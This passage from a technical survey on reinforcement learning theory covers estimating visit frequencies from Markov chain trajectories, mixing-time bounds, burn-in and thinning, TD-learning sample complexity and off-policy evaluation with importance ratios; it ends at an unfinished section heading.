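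The practical method plans during the run and needs a simulator of the environment. At each step it simulates possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on the actions that look best so far, and takes the best action found. Cutting the trajectory at $H$ steps adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$, or about 0.0002 for $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 100$. The planner did better than the best infinite-trials policy in eight of nine test settings and about equally well in the ninth. On the entropy goal in FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery moves, it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the infinite-trials policy and 0.51 for random actions, where lower is better. Each average is over ten runs.

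Even the expected single-trial value can hide a serious risk. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that should divide its time evenly among three rooms, where trying to enter the third may damage it beyond repair. A bold policy tries the door and gets either a very good or a very bad spread of visits. A cautious policy alternates between the two safe rooms and gets the same middling result every time. To choose between them, they minimise

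$$\frac1\theta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta f(\hat d)}\big],$$

where $\hat d$ comes from one trajectory and $\theta > 0$ sets the aversion to risk. As θ goes to zero this becomes the ordinary expected value, and the bold policy is better in their example. For larger θ the rare bad trajectories dominate the average, and the cautious policy is better.

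## Estimating visits from one long trajectory

A learner that cannot restart must estimate the stationary distribution μ of a fixed policy from a single run of $n$ steps. The error in the visit frequency $\hat d_n(s)$ has two parts, the noise around its expected value $\bar d_n(s)$ and the bias in $\bar d_n(s)$ caused by the starting state. If the induced chain has a finite mixing time, the mixing time bounds both parts.

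### Bias and noise from the mixing time

The expected frequency is the average of $d_0, \dots, d_{n-1}$. After $q$ mixing times the distance from $d_t$ to μ is at most $2^{-q}$. Each of the first $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps therefore contributes at most 1 to the sum of distances, each of the next $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps at most 1/2, and so on:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\bar d_n, \mu) \;\le\; \frac1n \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} 2^{-\lfloor t/t_{\text{mix}} \rfloor} \;\le\; \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{n}\Big(1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots\Big) = \frac{2\,t_{\text{mix}}}{n}. \tag{7}$$

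For the noise, suppose that the run starts from μ. The covariance between being in state $s$ at one time and being there $k$ steps later is $\mu(s)\,(P^k(s,s) - \mu(s))$, which is at most $\mu(s)\, 2^{-\lfloor k/t_{\text{mix}} \rfloor}$. Every step has neighbours on both sides, so these covariances count twice:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat d_n(s) \;\le\; \frac{\mu(s)}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-\lfloor k/t_{\text{mix}} \rfloor}\Big) \;\le\; \frac{(1 + 4\,t_{\text{mix}})\,\mu(s)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{5\,t_{\text{mix}}\,\mu(s)}{n}. \tag{8}$$

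As in (5), adding up the standard deviations over the states gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d_n - \mu\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_s \sqrt{\frac{5\,t_{\text{mix}}\,\mu(s)}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{5\,S\,t_{\text{mix}}}{n}}. \tag{9}$$

A run from any other start satisfies (8) with $\bar d_n(s)$ in place of $\mu(s)$, because the distributions from two starts also come within $2^{-q}$ of each other after $q$ mixing times. Its expected L1 error is therefore at most $\sqrt{5St_{\text{mix}}/n} + 4t_{\text{mix}}/n$. The last term is twice (7) because L1 distance is twice total variation.

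If we know only that bounded-time reachability holds with constants $(T, \delta)$, using the decay from (2) in the same sums gives a bias of at most $T/(S\delta n)$ and a variance of at most $(1 + 2T/(S\delta))\,\mu(s)/n$.

### Effective sample size

With $n$ independent draws from μ, the expected L1 error would be at most $\sqrt{S/n}$. Bound (9) has the same form with $n/(5t_{\text{mix}})$ in place of $n$. The effective sample size of a run is the number of independent draws that would give the same accuracy. For a single state and a long run it is close to

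$$\frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} \rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between being in the state now and being there $k$ steps later. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, describe the mixing-time penalty as a conservative reduction in effective sample size, and "conservative" can be an understatement. The table shows the standard deviation of one state's frequency after 10,000 steps, for runs started from μ.

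| Chain and state | Mixing time | Standard deviation | With independent draws | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy, state 3 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 10,000 |
| Random policy, state 1 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0043 | 18,000 |
| Two states, switches with probability 0.01 | 35 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | about 100 |
| Two states, switches with probability 0.99 | 35 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | about 1 million |

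Under the random policy in the three-state process, visits to state 3 behave like tosses of a fair coin, so each step counts as one independent draw. Each step is worth more than one draw for estimating visits to state 1, because the process cannot stay there for two steps in a row, which spaces the visits more evenly than independent draws would.

In the chain that switches with probability 0.01, a stay in either state lasts 100 steps on average, so 10,000 steps contain only about 100 stays and are roughly as informative as 100 independent samples. Bound (8) gives an upper limit of 0.094 on the standard deviation, about twice the true value. If the run starts in a fixed state, the bias is 0.0025, compared with the limit of 0.007 from (7).

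The chain that switches with probability 0.99 has the same mixing time as the sticky chain, but the typical error in its visit frequency is a hundred times smaller. Its correlations are just as large, but they alternate in sign and cancel. The derivation of (8) uses only an upper bound on the size of the correlations, so the mixing time limits how large the error can be but does not determine it.

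The mixing time can also be too pessimistic because it refers to the worst starting state. Judd and Esposito point out that this state may have a negligible stationary share, in which case a stationary run seldom visits it. They consider the average distance

$$\beta(k) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, \mathrm{TV}\big(P^k(s,\cdot), \mu\big),$$

and the average mixing time is the number of steps until β falls below a chosen threshold. Adding up the covariances with β gives an expected L1 error of at most $\sqrt{S(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} \beta(k))/n}$. Take a two-state chain in which one state holds the process for 1,000 steps on average but has a stationary share of only 0.001. Its mixing time is 1,384 steps, and for $n = 10{,}000$ bound (9) is 1.18, which is nearly useless because an L1 error cannot exceed 2. The bound with β is 0.032.

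### A bound that holds with high probability

The variance gives little information about rare, large errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, (8) limits the probability of an error of ε or more to $5t_{\text{mix}}\mu(s)/(n\varepsilon^2)$, so under this bound a failure probability ten times smaller requires a run ten times longer. A learner that checks many states or policies needs a small failure probability for each, so the required run grows with the number it checks.

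An exponential bound removes most of it. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, assumes a chain with fixed transition probabilities and a finite mixing time, and allows any start. Applied to visit frequencies, his inequality is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat d_n(s) - \bar d_n(s)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{9\,t_{\text{mix}}}\right). \tag{10}$$

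Suppose the learner wants the sticky chain's frequency to be within 0.1 of its expected value with probability at least 0.999. Chebyshev's inequality with (8) guarantees this after 8.75 million steps, and (10) guarantees it after about 120,000. A normal approximation suggests that about 27,000 are needed.

The proof divides the run into blocks of about $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps and tracks how the expected final frequency changes as each block is revealed. Whatever states a block contains, the distribution of later states soon becomes nearly the same, so one block can change this expectation by only about $t_{\text{mix}}/n$. The squared effects of the $n/t_{\text{mix}}$ blocks add up to order $t_{\text{mix}}/n$. If the states were revealed one at a time, each of the $n$ steps could have an effect of that same size, and the squares would add up to order $t_{\text{mix}}^2/n$, as in earlier bounds.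 Paulin's inequality also applies when the learner sees only a noisy signal of each state, and the bound then uses the mixing time of the underlying chain.

Ortner uses (10) to put confidence intervals around a policy's average reward. His version has μ in place of $\bar d_n$, which is exact for a run started from stationarity; for any other start the bias from (7) has to be added. For the whole distribution he obtains, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

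$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat d_n, \mu) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{38\,S\,t_{\text{mix}} \ln(2/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Keeping the expected error and the deviation from it as separate terms gives a smaller bound, as it did for many trajectories. Paulin's inequality for the total variation distance, combined with (9), yields

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat d_n, \mu) \;\le\; \frac12\sqrt{\frac{5\,S\,t_{\text{mix}}}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{4.5\,t_{\text{mix}} \ln(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

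for a stationary start. For the random policy with 10,000 steps and η = 0.05, this is 0.056, while Ortner's bound is 0.205.

For rare states (10) is poor, because it treats an error of 0.0001 alike whether the true share is 0.5 or 0.001. Chung, Lam and colleagues (2012), in *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains*, bound the relative error instead. Let $N_s$ be the number of visits to $s$ in $n$ steps. For an irreducible and aperiodic chain and $0 \le r \le 1$,

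$$\Pr\big(|N_s - n\mu(s)| \ge r\, n\mu(s)\big) \;\le\; 2c\,\|\varphi\|_\mu \exp\left(-\frac{r^2 \mu(s)\, n}{72\,T_{1/8}}\right),$$

where $T_{1/8}$ is the number of steps after which the distance from stationary is at most 1/8 from any start, and $c$ is a constant that they do not specify. The factor $\|\varphi\|_\mu = \sqrt{\sum_i \varphi(i)^2/\mu(i)}$ accounts for the starting distribution φ. It is 1 for a stationary start and $1/\sqrt{\mu(i)}$ for a start in state $i$.

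The exponent contains $\mu(s)$, whereas (10) with $\varepsilon = r\mu(s)$ contains $\mu(s)^2$. Paulin gives a similar relative bound with explicit constants for stationary starts. In the earlier chain, where the rare state has share 0.001 and the mixing time is 2, estimating that share to within 10% with probability 95% takes 3.3 billion steps by (10), 15 million by Paulin's bound, and about 1.2 million by the normal approximation.

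### What no estimator can know

No estimator can avoid the dependence on the mixing time. For example, a run might start in region A and cross to region B with probability 0.01 at each step. B's stationary share is 1/2 if the process returns to A with probability 0.01 per step, and 1/4 if it returns with probability 0.03. These two processes produce runs with the same probabilities until the first crossing. Given a run with no crossing, any estimator therefore gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong by at least 1/8 for at least one of them. A run of 100 steps contains no crossing with probability 0.37.

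Crossing once is not enough either, because the share of B depends on how long stays in B last compared with stays in A, and these lengths vary widely. Estimating their average to relative accuracy ε takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ stays, each lasting on the order of $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps. The learner therefore needs about $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is the rate that (8) guarantees. Chung and colleagues use a sticky two-state chain in a similar way to show that the mixing time must appear in their exponent.

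The dependence on the number of states in (9) is also necessary. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, study a chain that at each step draws a fresh state from μ with probability $p$ and otherwise stays where it is. Its mixing time lies between $1/(2p)$ and $2/p$. We can simulate $n$ steps of this chain using about $np$ independent draws from μ and coin tosses that do not depend on μ, so the run contains no more information about μ than those draws do. With $np$ draws from a distribution on $S$ states, the best possible worst-case L1 error is of order $\sqrt{S/(np)}$, the same order as $\sqrt{S\,t_{\text{mix}}/n}$.

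When there are more states than effective draws, the learner will miss most states, but it can still estimate their total stationary weight. For independent draws, the classical Good–Turing estimate of this unseen weight is the number of states that occur exactly once, divided by $n$. This estimate is far too low on sticky chains. Let $p = 0.01$ and let μ be uniform over a million states. A run of 10,000 steps visits about 100 states, leaving 99.99% of the stationary weight unseen. The Good–Turing estimate is at most 1% on average, because a state that has appeared once nearly always appears again at the next step.

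Pananjady and colleagues correct this by ignoring neighbouring steps. Their estimate is the fraction of steps in the run whose state does not occur outside a window around that step, where the window is longer than the mixing time. Its mean squared error is of order $t_{\text{mix}}/n$ up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states, and no estimator can improve on this rate by more than that factor.

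Plain visit frequencies also tend to underestimate the total share of states that the run has visited only a few times. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, therefore use the windowed method for states with few visits and plain frequencies for the rest. For each number of visits, starting from zero, they estimate the combined share of all states visited that many times. The expected total variation error is of order $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}\, n^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors.

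A path that has not yet visited a rare state is also uninformative about how fast the chain mixes. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) proves a lower bound for estimating the mixing time.

### Several runs side by side

Using $K$ independent runs of $n$ steps each is a middle case between one long run and many restarts. The runs might come from $K$ identical machines that all start in the same state. Averaging their frequencies divides the variance in (8) by $K$ but leaves the bias at up to $2t_{\text{mix}}/n$.

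The table gives the errors in the estimated share of state A when 10,000 steps of the sticky chain are split among runs that all start in A.

| Runs | Steps per run | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.217 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.457 | 0.005 |

The last row is the most dangerous in practice because its runs agree closely with one another. A learner that estimated its error from their spread would report a share of 0.957 with a standard error of 0.005, although the true share is 0.5.

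Leskelä and Dreveton (2025), in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*, analyse parallel runs whose transition probabilities may differ slightly. Their error bound for the stationary distribution contains a term for the start that does not shrink as the number of runs grows, so their estimate is consistent only if each run becomes long compared with the effect of its start. Long runs are indeed required, but the term is much larger than the true bias. For the sticky chain with runs of 10,000 steps from state A, the term is 0.31, while the true bias is 0.0025. The term falls like $1/\sqrt n$, whereas (7) falls like $1/n$.

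Short runs are more useful if the learner counts transitions instead of visits. Wherever a run starts, each visit to a state gives a new draw from the same transition probabilities. So once the runs contain enough data, Leskelä and Dreveton's error bound for the transition matrix depends on the total number of steps, not the effective number. They simulated a walk on a cycle of ten states, dividing 10,000 observations among different numbers of identical chains, and the error in the transition matrix stayed roughly constant.

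The learner can then solve $\mu \hat P = \mu$ for the stationary distribution, which removes the lasting bias. With 100,000 runs of 10 steps in the sticky chain, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.014, while the visit frequencies are still off by 0.457. With 1,000 such runs, the data contain about three returns from B to A, too few for a useful estimate. One run of 10,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.05 by either method, because slow mixing turns small errors in the transition probabilities into large errors in μ.

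A learner that doesn't need μ can avoid that amplification. In *Markov Metrical Task Systems*, Coester and Tudose (2026) consider a server that moves between locations to meet requests generated by a Markov chain. From one observed trajectory, they find a policy whose average cost is within ε of the best. Up to logarithms, the required length is the sum of a term of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and one of order $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon$, so the mixing time doesn't multiply $1/\varepsilon^2$.

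### Discarding early steps

The usual remedy for the bias is burn-in, which means discarding the early part of each run. If the learner drops the first $q$ mixing times, the remaining distances in (7) all carry a factor $2^{-q}$, and the bias is at most

$$2^{-q}\,\frac{2\,t_{\text{mix}}}{n - q\,t_{\text{mix}}}.$$

Discarding early steps as burn-in shortens the run and so adds noise. For one long run this usually does more harm than good, because the bias is of order $t_{\text{mix}}/n$ and the noise is of order $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}/n}$, which is much larger. In the sticky chain, discarding 200 of 10,000 steps raises the root mean squared error slightly, from 0.0496 to 0.0501. But with 100 runs of 1,000 steps, discarding the first 200 steps of each lowers the error from 0.029 to 0.017. Burn-in starts to matter when the number of runs is comparable to $n/t_{\text{mix}}$, because averaging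 over the runs then makes the noise as small as the bias.

Burn-in is also useful in proofs, because many theorems assume a stationary start, as the results of Pananjady and colleagues do. Paulin shows that after burn-in the probability of any event differs from its stationary value by at most the remaining total variation distance. Dropping the first $\log_2(1/\eta)$ mixing times, rounded up, therefore adds at most η to the failure probability.

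### Keeping only every m-th step

Thinning keeps only every $m$-th state of the run. If $m$ is several mixing times, the remaining states are nearly independent, but the estimate does not improve. Suppose the run starts from stationarity and $m$ divides its length $n$. Each of the $m$ possible starting offsets gives a thinned estimate, and these estimates all have the same variance. The full estimate is their average, and an average of quantities with equal variance cannot have a larger variance than any one of them.

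For 10,000 steps of the sticky chain, the loss depends on the spacing as follows.

| States kept | Number | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.050 |
| Every 35th | 286 | 0.051 |
| Every 100th | 100 | 0.057 |
| Every 350th | 29 | 0.093 |

A learner that has to store each state or run a heavy computation on it can thus discard 97% of the run with almost no increase in error. But if it spaces the states it keeps ten mixing times apart to make them nearly independent, its error almost doubles.

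Thinning increases the error far more in the chain that switches with probability 0.99. If the learner keeps every second state, the alternating correlations no longer cancel, and the standard deviation rises from 0.0005 to 0.05. If the chain switched at every step, the learner would see only one of the two states.

Proofs can use the same division into thinned runs without discarding any states. Chung and colleagues split a run into $T_{1/8}$ interleaved runs, each of which takes every $T_{1/8}$-th step and so mixes in one of its own steps. They bound each interleaved run with a method for fast-mixing chains, then combine the bounds with Jensen's inequality. Requiring all the interleaved runs to be accurate at once would be simpler, but it would multiply the failure probability by $T_{1/8}$.

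Wei and colleagues build the spacing into their learning algorithm for ergodic MDPs. It measures rewards over windows that begin in a given state and averages the results, leaving at least $4t_{\text{mix}} \log_2 n$ steps between windows, where $n$ is the total number of steps. The gaps make the windows nearly independent, which simplifies the analysis, but the algorithm does not use the rewards in the gaps for that state's estimate.

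## Value estimates, and data collected under a different policy

Many learners need values more than visit frequencies. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward when the process starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. From here on, $H$ denotes this effective horizon instead of a trajectory length.

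Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, stores an estimate $V(s)$ for every state. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it changes one of them:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \kappa\,\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big). \tag{11}$$

The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a new estimate of the value of $s$, and the step size κ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. The estimates for all other states do not change.

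In $n$ steps the process visits its rarest state about $\mu_{\min} n$ times, so if each state needs $m$ updates, the trajectory must have about $m/\mu_{\min}$ steps. When the process spends equal time in all $S$ states, $1/\mu_{\min} = S$ and the trajectory needs about $mS$ steps, which is no more than the number of samples the learner would need if it queried a simulator about each state in turn.

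### A bound for one trajectory

Peng proves that TD learning estimates every value to within ε, for $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$ and with high probability, after a number of transitions of order

$$\frac{\varrho H^3}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} + h_\star \tag{12}$$

up to logarithms. The factor ϱ is 1 if the learner follows the policy it evaluates. The second term, $h_\star$, is the largest expected hitting time of the reversed chain, which moves from $x$ to $y$ with probability $\mu(y)P(y,x)/\mu(x)$ and describes the process run backwards in time.

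The first term comes from a trade-off in choosing the step size κ. An update moves $V(s)$ a fraction κ of the way to a target whose error is smaller by a factor γ, so in the worst case it removes only a fraction $\kappa(1-\gamma) = \kappa/H$ of the error. The rarest state gets one update every $1/\mu_{\min}$ steps, so the initial error takes about $H/(\kappa\mu_{\min})$ steps to decay. A larger κ shortens this time but adds more noise from recent transitions. Peng shows that the noise is of order $H\sqrt{\kappa}$, so κ must be of order $\varepsilon^2/H^2$, and the decay time becomes $H^3/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$.

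The one-step variances, suitably discounted along a trajectory, add up to the variance of the total discounted reward. That total lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2$. A cruder calculation allows each transition a variance of up to $H^2$, for a total of $\kappa H^3$ over $H$ steps, and this extra factor of $H$ is why it gives $H^4$.

Peng bounds the second term by tracing the weight of the initial guesses backwards through the trajectory, as if it were a particle. The particle stays in a state until the reversed trajectory reaches that state. It then remains there with probability $1-\kappa$, moves with probability $\kappa\gamma$ to the state that came next in the original trajectory, or disappears with probability $\kappa(1-\gamma)$. Its probability of surviving to the beginning of the trajectory equals the weight that the initial guesses still have in the final estimate.

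The particle makes $H-1$ moves on average, and after each one it waits for the reversed trajectory to reach its new position. The average wait after a move from state $i$ is $1/\mu(i) - 1$ plus the change in a quantity between the old state and the new one. These changes cancel along the particle's path, leaving a single $h_\star$, whereas the total would be of order $H h_\star$ if every wait could be as long as $h_\star$. The $1/\mu(i) - 1$ terms add up to at most about $H/\mu_{\min}$, which the first term absorbs.

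For values, unlike for long-run shares, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is not multiplied by a mixing time. Slow mixing amplified the effect of small errors in the transition probabilities on long-run shares, but discounting limits the amplification for values to a factor of about $H$.

The proof also works when $d_t$ does not converge. It requires the reversed chain to reach every state in finite expected time, which is true of every finite irreducible chain, including the warehouse with seasons. For an aperiodic chain, $h_\star$ is at most of order $t_{\text{mix}}/\mu_{\min}$ up to a logarithmic factor, which gives a version of (12) with the mixing time as an additive term. If the chain satisfies bounded-time reachability with constants $(T, \delta)$, then $\mu_{\min} \ge \delta$. Peng's identity for reversed hitting times also gives $h_\star \le 2T/\delta$, because the average hitting time from a stationary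 start is the same in both directions.

### A worked example

Take $\gamma = 0.95$, $\mu_{\min} = 1/4$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varrho = 1$, which fits the random policy in the three-state process. Then $H = 20$, and the first term is

$$\frac{20^3}{0.25 \times 0.1^2} = 3.2 \text{ million}.$$

The chain is reversible, so $h_\star$ is only 3.33. Peng compares the result with earlier bounds by Li and colleagues, which give the following orders for this chain.

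| Method | Transitions, up to logarithms | Leading term here |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning with a simulator | $SH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.4 million |
| TD learning, one trajectory (2024) | $H^4/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2) + t_{\text{mix}}H/\mu_{\min}$ | 64 million |
| Variance-reduced TD learning, one trajectory (2022) | $H^3/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2) + t_{\text{mix}}H/\mu_{\min}$ | 3.2 million |
| TD learning, one trajectory (Peng) | $H^3/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2) + h_\star$ | 3.2 million |

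Peng thus obtains the better first term and a smaller second term without modifying the algorithm. The second term makes no difference in this example, but it can dominate in others. For a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability $10^{-7}$ at each step, $t_{\text{mix}}H/\mu_{\min}$ is about 139 million, while $h_\star$ is about 1.

The figure of 3.2 million leaves out constants and logarithms, which are very large. For a failure probability of 5%, Peng's explicit theorem requires a step size of about $4 \times 10^{-10}$ and 27 trillion transitions. An easy instance needs far fewer transitions than either figure. If the process gives a reward of 1 in state 3, the random policy's values are 9.5, 9.5 and 10.5. A learner that knows the rewards and computes values from observed transition frequencies needs about 35,000 steps, by the normal approximation, to get within 0.1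 of these values with probability 95%.

### What the lower bound covers

Any method must wait for its first visit to a rare state to learn the reward there. In the earlier chain with a common and a rare state ($\alpha = 1/2$, $p = 0.001$), suppose the rare state gives a reward of either 0 or 1 per step, and the learner starts in the common state without knowing which. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the value of the rare state is 0 or 1.92. Both cases produce the same data until the first visit, so by Peng's argument a learner needs about 4,600 steps to keep its failure probability at or below 5% in each case, even if it knows every transition probability.

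Peng's main lower bound shows that both terms of (12) are necessary in one family of processes with three states and two actions. The learner knows the rewards and policies, but must estimate the probability of switching between two rare states, only one of which gives a reward. Two switching probabilities can lead to clearly different values yet be so close that telling them apart takes order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ visits to those states.

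This matches (12) up to logarithms in the worst case over processes with given limits on $\mu_{\min}$ and $h_\star$. The theorem requires $H \ge 64$, or γ of at least about 0.984, so it does not cover the worked example, where $\gamma = 0.95$. With $\varrho = 1$ it also requires the limit on $h_\star$ to be at least $8H/\mu_{\min}$. It therefore does not show that a fast chain such as the random policy's needs 3.2 million transitions.

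### Evaluating a policy the learner does not follow

Often the data come from a behaviour policy $b$, while the learner wants to evaluate a target policy π. A hospital may have records of one treatment rule and want to assess another before using it. TD learning can correct for the difference by multiplying the change in (11) by the importance ratio

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}$$

of the observed action. Averaged over the actions of $b$, the weighted transitions out of $s$ have exactly the probabilities $P_\pi(s,s')$, since $\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,w\,p(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$. This requires $b$ to give positive probability to every action that π might take.

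In (12), ϱ is an upper bound on these ratios. The average of $w$ is 1, so the average of $w^2$ is at most ϱ, and the noise variance grows by at most a factor of ϱ. Both $\mu_{\min}$ and $h_\star$ refer to the chain of $b$. The chain of π can have transient states or be periodic.

For instance, a learner can follow the random policy and evaluate the cycling policy. The ratios are 0 or 2, so the first term doubles to 6.4 million, and the learner obtains the value of state 3 even though the cycling policy never returns there. In the opposite direction, where $b$ is the cycling policy with an exploration floor of 0.05 and π is the random policy, ϱ is 10 and $\mu_{\min}$ is 1/11, so the first term is 88 million. Without the floor, the data would contain no information about half of π's actions. Hamza and Chen therefore collect all the data with a fixed exploring policy.

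### Why long products of ratios fail

The oldest way to estimate the visits of π from trajectories of $b$ is to weight each whole trajectory by the product of its importance ratios. This product equals the trajectory's probability under π divided by its probability under $b$, so the weighted visit frequencies are unbiased. The transition probabilities cancel in the division, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

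Their variance is the difficulty. Suppose $b$ is the random policy with two actions and π is deterministic. A trajectory with 20 choices has weight $2^{20}$ if every action agrees with π and weight zero otherwise, so only about one trajectory in a million counts. Even a mild difference between policies becomes serious over time. If π takes a with probability 0.6 in every state, each step multiplies the mean squared weight by

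$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.4^2}{0.5} = 1.04,$$

which gives 50 after 100 steps and about 330 million after 500.

This growth also occurs beyond the example. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that under standard ergodicity conditions and bounded log-ratios, the variance of the weighted value estimate grows at least exponentially with trajectory length if the policies differ and π earns a positive reward. The product tends to zero with probability 1, although its mean stays at 1. A typical data set of long trajectories therefore gives an estimate near zero, and very rare trajectories with huge weights raise the average to the true value.

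The two policies in the mild example nevertheless have the same long-run share of visits to each state. Any policy that takes action a with the same probability in all three states has long-run shares (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). So the correct weight for a single step is 1.2 or 0.8, depending on the action, however long the trajectory is. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) make the same observation about two policies that move in opposite directions around a circle, and propose weighting single steps by how often the two policies visit each state.

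### Ratios of visits and estimated transitions

Write $d_b(s,a)$ for the share of the data in each state-action pair and $d_\pi(s,a)$ for the share under π. The visitation ratio

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}$$

turns averages over the data into averages over the visits of π. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) discusses estimators built on this idea under their usual name, marginalized importance sampling. At any one time, the visitation ratio equals the average of the long product over all the trajectories of $b$ that arrive at that pair, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show. It thus averages out differences between paths that no longer matter once the process has arrived. If the ratios are bounded, the variance of the estimated total reward over $n$ steps grows at most like $n^2$, so that of the average reward per step stays bounded.

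Visitation ratios do not always reduce variance over short trajectories. In a two-step example from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, the variance is 0.23 with products and 0.32 with exact visitation ratios, because the correlation between the weighted rewards at the two steps differs between the two methods. The rate $n^2$ is the best possible in general. If the first action decides which of two separate paths the process follows, every later step has the same weight, 0 or 2, and a longer trajectory adds no information.

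The learner still has to estimate the ratio. In a small process it can count transitions to get $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$, combine them into $\hat P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$ and solve

$$\hat d = (1-\gamma)\,d_0 + \gamma\, \hat d\, \hat P_\pi$$

for the discounted state visits. This needs no products of ratios. Alternatively, it can look for an ω that satisfies, for every function $f$ of a state-action pair,

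$$\mathbb{E}_{d_b}\big[\omega(X)\,\big(f(X) - \gamma f(X')\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(X_0)],$$

where $X$ is a pair from the data, $X'$ combines the observed next state with an action from π, and $X_0$ is the first pair under π. If $f$ is 1 for one pair and 0 for the rest, this is the flow equation for that pair. With a separate ratio for each pair, and with averages over π's actions computed exactly, both methods therefore give the same estimate. Ratios have the advantage when there are too many states to count and the learner has to fit a function.

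For finite processes, *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) gives a sample size of order $n^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $n$ steps, if $b$ visits every state-action pair with probability of order $1/(SA)$. The known lower bound is smaller by a factor of $n$, so both are polynomial in the episode length.

### A finite-sample bound and its coverage condition

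*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives a bound for fitted ratios. The method starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. Each iteration moves the currently weighted data one step forward under π, mixes in the starting distribution and fits a new ratio to the result. With unlimited data and a suitable family of functions that contains the true ratio, each iteration reduces the relative entropy between the estimate and the truth to at most γ times its previous value.

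Let $\hat d$ be the data distribution weighted by the fitted ratio. With $n$ independent transitions, as many independent draws from the starting distribution and enough iterations, their bound implies that with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$\|\hat d - d_\pi\|_1 \;\le\; C\,H \ln(en) \sqrt{r_n^2 + \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{n}}, \tag{13}$$

where $r_n$ measures the complexity of the family. With a separate ratio for each pair, $r_n^2$ is of order $SA\ln(n)/n$, and the error falls like $H\sqrt{SA/n}$ up to logarithms.

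The coverage condition requires a positive share of the data for every pair that can occur under π, either at the start or one step after a pair in the data. By induction, the data then cover every pair π can reach. The ratios must also be bounded, and $C$ grows with their bound. The method fits logarithms of ratios, so it needs a positive ratio for every pair in the data. A learner evaluating the cycling policy from state 1 would therefore have to discard the data from state 3 first. The theorem leaves some exponents in $C$ unspecified, so (13) gives a rate but no usable sample size.

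Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, show the cost of coverage explicitly. Suppose that at step $t$ of an episode the visits of π exceed those in the data by a factor of at most $C_t^x$ in any state, and its action probabilities exceed those of $b$ by at most $C_t^a$. For a finite process, their method estimates the state distribution at every step to within ε in L1 distance using order

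$$\frac{S\,n\,\big(\sum_t C_t^x C_t^a\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithms. With three states, 20 steps, both factors equal to 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 38 million. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies it by 8, whereas the worst-case variance of the products would go from about $10^6$ to about $10^{12}$.

Both results assume independent samples, at least within each time step. Transitions from one long trajectory are dependent, and *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) warns that the covariances across time can inflate the variance of a ratio-based estimate. A learner could restart after each recorded transition or record transitions several mixing times apart, though spacing them again requires the chain of $b$ to mix.

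### When the data leave something out

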